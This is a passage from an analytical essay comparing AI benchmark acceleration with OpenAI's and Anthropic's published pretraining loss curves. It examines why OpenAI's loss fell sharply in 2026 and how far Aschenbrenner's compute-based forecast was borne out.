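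The estimated date of the bend, April 2024, is five months before OpenAI previewed o1. If reasoning models caused the change, the estimate is a little early, which is unsurprising for a bend fitted to a small number of record-setting releases. The older scores are also imprecise. GPT-4's interval, 114.6 to 132.7, is wide enough to change the slope before the bend considerably.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines the connection with reasoning models more closely. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and judged each curve by how well it predicted the results of later models. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and a combined score on mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning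 models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, but notes that the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could go undetected.

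The timing suggests that post-training and longer answers caused the speed-up, but it doesn't show how much each contributed, because within a few months developers greatly increased reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning and used more compute on each answer. The three measures that sped up also focus heavily on mathematics and programming, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of work. They confirm each other less strongly than three independent measurements would, because researchers design new benchmarks to tell current models apart, and a bias in that choice could make several measures speed up in the same year.

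### What the loss curves separate

Benchmarks test finished models, so a higher score could come from a better base model or from better post-training. Pretraining loss measures only the base model, and overfeed.news notes that, according to OpenAI, even chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower it. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses in November 2026 to argue that companies should use perplexity to set shared safety limits, and Kaplan responded in December by publishing Anthropic's.

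OpenAI's curve covers 13 models, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which means that they typically assigned the correct next token a probability of 37% and 40% respectively (*e* to the power of minus the loss). The curve then hardly moved for almost three years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure, and that the one clear exception in between was GPT-4.5, a larger model. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

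The index supports him. It rose by 26 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, over three times the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while the loss stayed nearly flat. Nostalgebraist showed that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. OpenAI's finished models were therefore improving faster than before, even though its base models had stalled.

Kaplan compares individual models using Anthropic's own version of the index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives his figures. The last column of the table has Epoch AI's scores for the same models.

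| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | nearly the same as 3.6 and 3.7 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | nearly the same as 3.5 and 3.7 | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | nearly the same as 3.5 and 3.6 | 140 | 141.6 |

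The two indices differ slightly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. The choice of index makes little difference for these models.

GPT-4.5 and o3 are close to a natural experiment because OpenAI built both from GPT-4o, improving the base model to make GPT-4.5 and the post-training to make o3. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points on Anthropic's index and o3 gained 22, although GPT-4.5 was clearly better at predicting text. Across the three Claude models, scores also rose 10 points while loss stayed almost constant. In Kaplan's words, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

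The comparison is limited because GPT-4.5 never received o3's reasoning training. If better base models gain more from post-training, the comparison understates GPT-4.5's advantage. It shows which change improved performance more at the time, but not how much the better base model would have added when combined with reasoning training.

The same fall in loss also does not always bring the same gain in ability. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, Epoch AI's index rose 7.2 points while loss fell by 0.08, or 0.9 points per 0.01. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the index rose 8.8 points while loss fell by 0.028, or 3.2 points per 0.01. Even at the higher rate, a fall of 0.01 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would explain only about 3 points of the index's 26-point rise. In the open-weight reasoning models that Ivanov studied, about half of the improvement came from gains that perplexity does not measure. At OpenAI, that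 share was probably closer to nine tenths over these three years.

### What a flat curve can hide

OpenAI's researchers may have improved their pretraining methods even though the loss curve is flat, because they may have used the improvements to make models cheaper. GPT-4o, for instance, was much cheaper to run than GPT-4. Some models on the curve may also share a base model. Epoch AI thinks o1 is probably built on GPT-4o, in which case their equal losses count as only one data point.

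A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may also have hidden some improvement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve doesn't correct for a switch of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens (an invented figure). The same total loss would be averaged over fewer tokens, so GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token would become 0.96, and GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be an improvement of nearly 6%. This could explain a flat line between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but not the flat line that followed, unless OpenAI kept changing its tokenizer.

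Anthropic's curve is evidence against reading the flat stretch in OpenAI's curve as a limit of pretraining in general. It covers models from the first Claude to the company's most capable internal model. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's observation that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The heights of the two curves cannot be compared because each company tests on its own data. Their slopes are hardly more comparable, since some text leaves a model more to learn than other text. Readers can still compare whether and when each curve became steeper.

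### A sevenfold change of pace

OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss curve for METR, with the bend in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. By November, OpenAI had a model with a loss of about 0.76, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 47%.

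The factor of seven is less certain than the change in slope itself. The earlier slope is so close to zero that small changes to it greatly change the ratio, and according to Techkoll, METR now gives a range of four to ten depending on the fit. The earlier line also averages a quick drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the long flat stretch after it.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in about five or six months at the new rate, or about three years at the old one. A forecast that ends in December 2027 therefore depends heavily on whether the new rate lasts.

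### From loss to orders of magnitude

It would be convenient to convert these losses into orders of magnitude and check Aschenbrenner's total directly. That requires the floor F and the exponent a of the scaling law

L = F + k × E^−a

Here L is the loss, E is effective compute and k is a constant. Suppose a company's loss falls from L₁ to L₂. Subtracting the floor from both, dividing one by the other and taking logarithms removes k and leaves

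orders of magnitude gained = (1 / a) × log((L₁ − F) / (L₂ − F))

This calculation requires the floor F and the exponent a, and the answer is very sensitive to both. The table applies the formula to two stretches of OpenAI's curve. The exponent of 0.05 comes from the 2020 scaling law, and 0.1 is close to what the MIT researchers measured for a modern transformer. The floors are invented, but the true floor must be below 0.68 if Pachocki is right that models will reach that loss.

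| Floor | Exponent | GPT-4 to o3 (0.91 to 0.902) | GPT-4 to the best reported loss (0.91 to 0.76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 orders | 1.6 orders |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.0 |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 7.5 |
| 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 3.7 |

Aschenbrenner's trend of one order of magnitude a year gives 3.7 orders between March 2023 and November 2026. The last column ranges from 0.8 to 7.5, so OpenAI's base models could be far behind that trend, on it or far ahead. To narrow the range, outsiders would need to know how much compute each model used. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes OpenAI's chart as proof that pretraining still works, but would like to see it plotted against training compute. That plot would still combine the effects of compute and better methods, because the 13 models were not all trained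 the same way. Estimating the exponent without the effect of better methods requires models of different sizes trained by one method.

The column for GPT-4 to o3 is much more informative, because the gain is less than a third of an order of magnitude whatever the floor and exponent, while the trend gives about 2 orders for the same 25 months. A hidden 5% tokenizer effect could raise the gain to about 1.2 orders with a floor of 0.5 and the smaller exponent, or to about 1.8 in the most extreme row. The gain therefore likely fell short of the trend, but by how much is uncertain.

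The formula also limits what could explain the bend. For a given floor and exponent, each order of magnitude of effective compute removes a fixed proportion of the loss above the floor, so a curve that falls seven times as fast needs at least seven times as many orders a year. If OpenAI's base models had been gaining one order a year before 2026, they would have needed at least seven a year afterwards. That is a factor of ten million, far more than any known combination of chips and ideas could provide. If they had been gaining only a quarter of an order a year, they would have needed at least 1.75.

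### Why the curve bent

This makes a long stall before 2026 the most natural starting point. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed its problems. According to gw, OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could also use the computing capacity that had accumulated during those years. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for further, larger runs between Spud and GPT-6.2 about half a year later. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

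The long-run average is consistent with gw's account. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in November 2026, or about 0.04 a year. It had fallen by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, in about one year if one uses Epoch AI's date for GPT-3.5. Loss has therefore fallen more slowly over the stall and recovery combined than it did before. This does not show that research has slowed, because each step down gets harder as loss approaches the floor. On gw's account, the steep stretch is temporary, and OpenAI will return to a gentler slope when it has used up the delayed work and the spare capacity.

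More compute probably contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much without the figures Raschka asks for. Anthropic's disclosure about its own training runs is a reason not to assume that a much better base model used far more compute.

AI-assisted research does not explain the start of the bend well. A model released in March 2026 began its main training run around the end of 2025, and most of the ideas in it were older. Even in March, OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the two- to four-hour tasks they received. That rate had doubled by late 2026, so agents may have helped more with the models of that period. METR attributes most of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance, but that assessment concerns finished models and a different company.

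The way OpenAI measured the curve could also explain some of its shape. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. OpenAI also tested every model on the company's own code, and Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous things developers adjust. Training on more code will lower a model's loss on code without improving its predictions of a history book as much. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists a related objection from Kaplan, that developers can shift the number by changing the training set-up and the test format.

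Anthropic's loss curve is the best check on OpenAI's results, because neither a fault in OpenAI's test nor a stall at OpenAI would affect it. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. This makes it unlikely that the speed-up is purely an artefact of OpenAI's test. It also suggests that something the two companies share, such as new chips or help from AI, contributed to the speed-up, though at OpenAI most of it was recovery from the stall.

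If base models suddenly began improving so much faster, abilities should have too, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index starts rising faster at that point. Techkoll describes a possible explanation from three METR researchers, in a research note that went through less review than METR's reports. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. OpenAI's models would then have gained mostly from better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025, and more from lower loss in 2026, so the index could rise steadily even though the source of the gains had changed. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers fitted it after the fact. They could test it by holding answer length fixed and checking whether scores then rise faster in 2026.

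### Right for the reasons it gave?

Aschenbrenner expected the leap from smart high-schooler to expert to come largely from a base model with about 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. Expert-level scores arrived well before such a model. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, though its base model was barely better at predicting text. Judging by the loss curve, his forecast would have looked far off track at the end of 2025 if unhobbling had added nothing.

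Aschenbrenner deserves some credit for guessing that a little reinforcement learning might unlock long reasoning. His remark that a remote worker might not need a base model much better than GPT-4 has also proved more accurate than his forecast of 5 orders of magnitude. His mistake was to base his numerical case on compute and algorithmic efficiency, which he could count, when unhobbling, which he left uncounted, produced most of the gains at OpenAI for almost three years.

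In 2026 his original mechanism returned, as base models improved quickly. Pachocki associates the breakthroughs in mathematics with a loss of about 0.76. The model behind them presumably also benefited from two more years of progress in reinforcement learning, so its results can't be credited to pretraining alone. An accurate forecast of the loss would also not have been enough to predict those results. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, remarked in a post that Mowshowitz quotes.

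The essay also predicted which gains would bring which abilities. Larger base models would supply the expertise, and unhobbling would turn a chatbot into a colleague who could finish a project. OpenAI's record up to the end of 2025 was nearly the reverse. Post-training supplied most of the new expertise, and an AI colleague that can work alone for weeks has not yet arrived.
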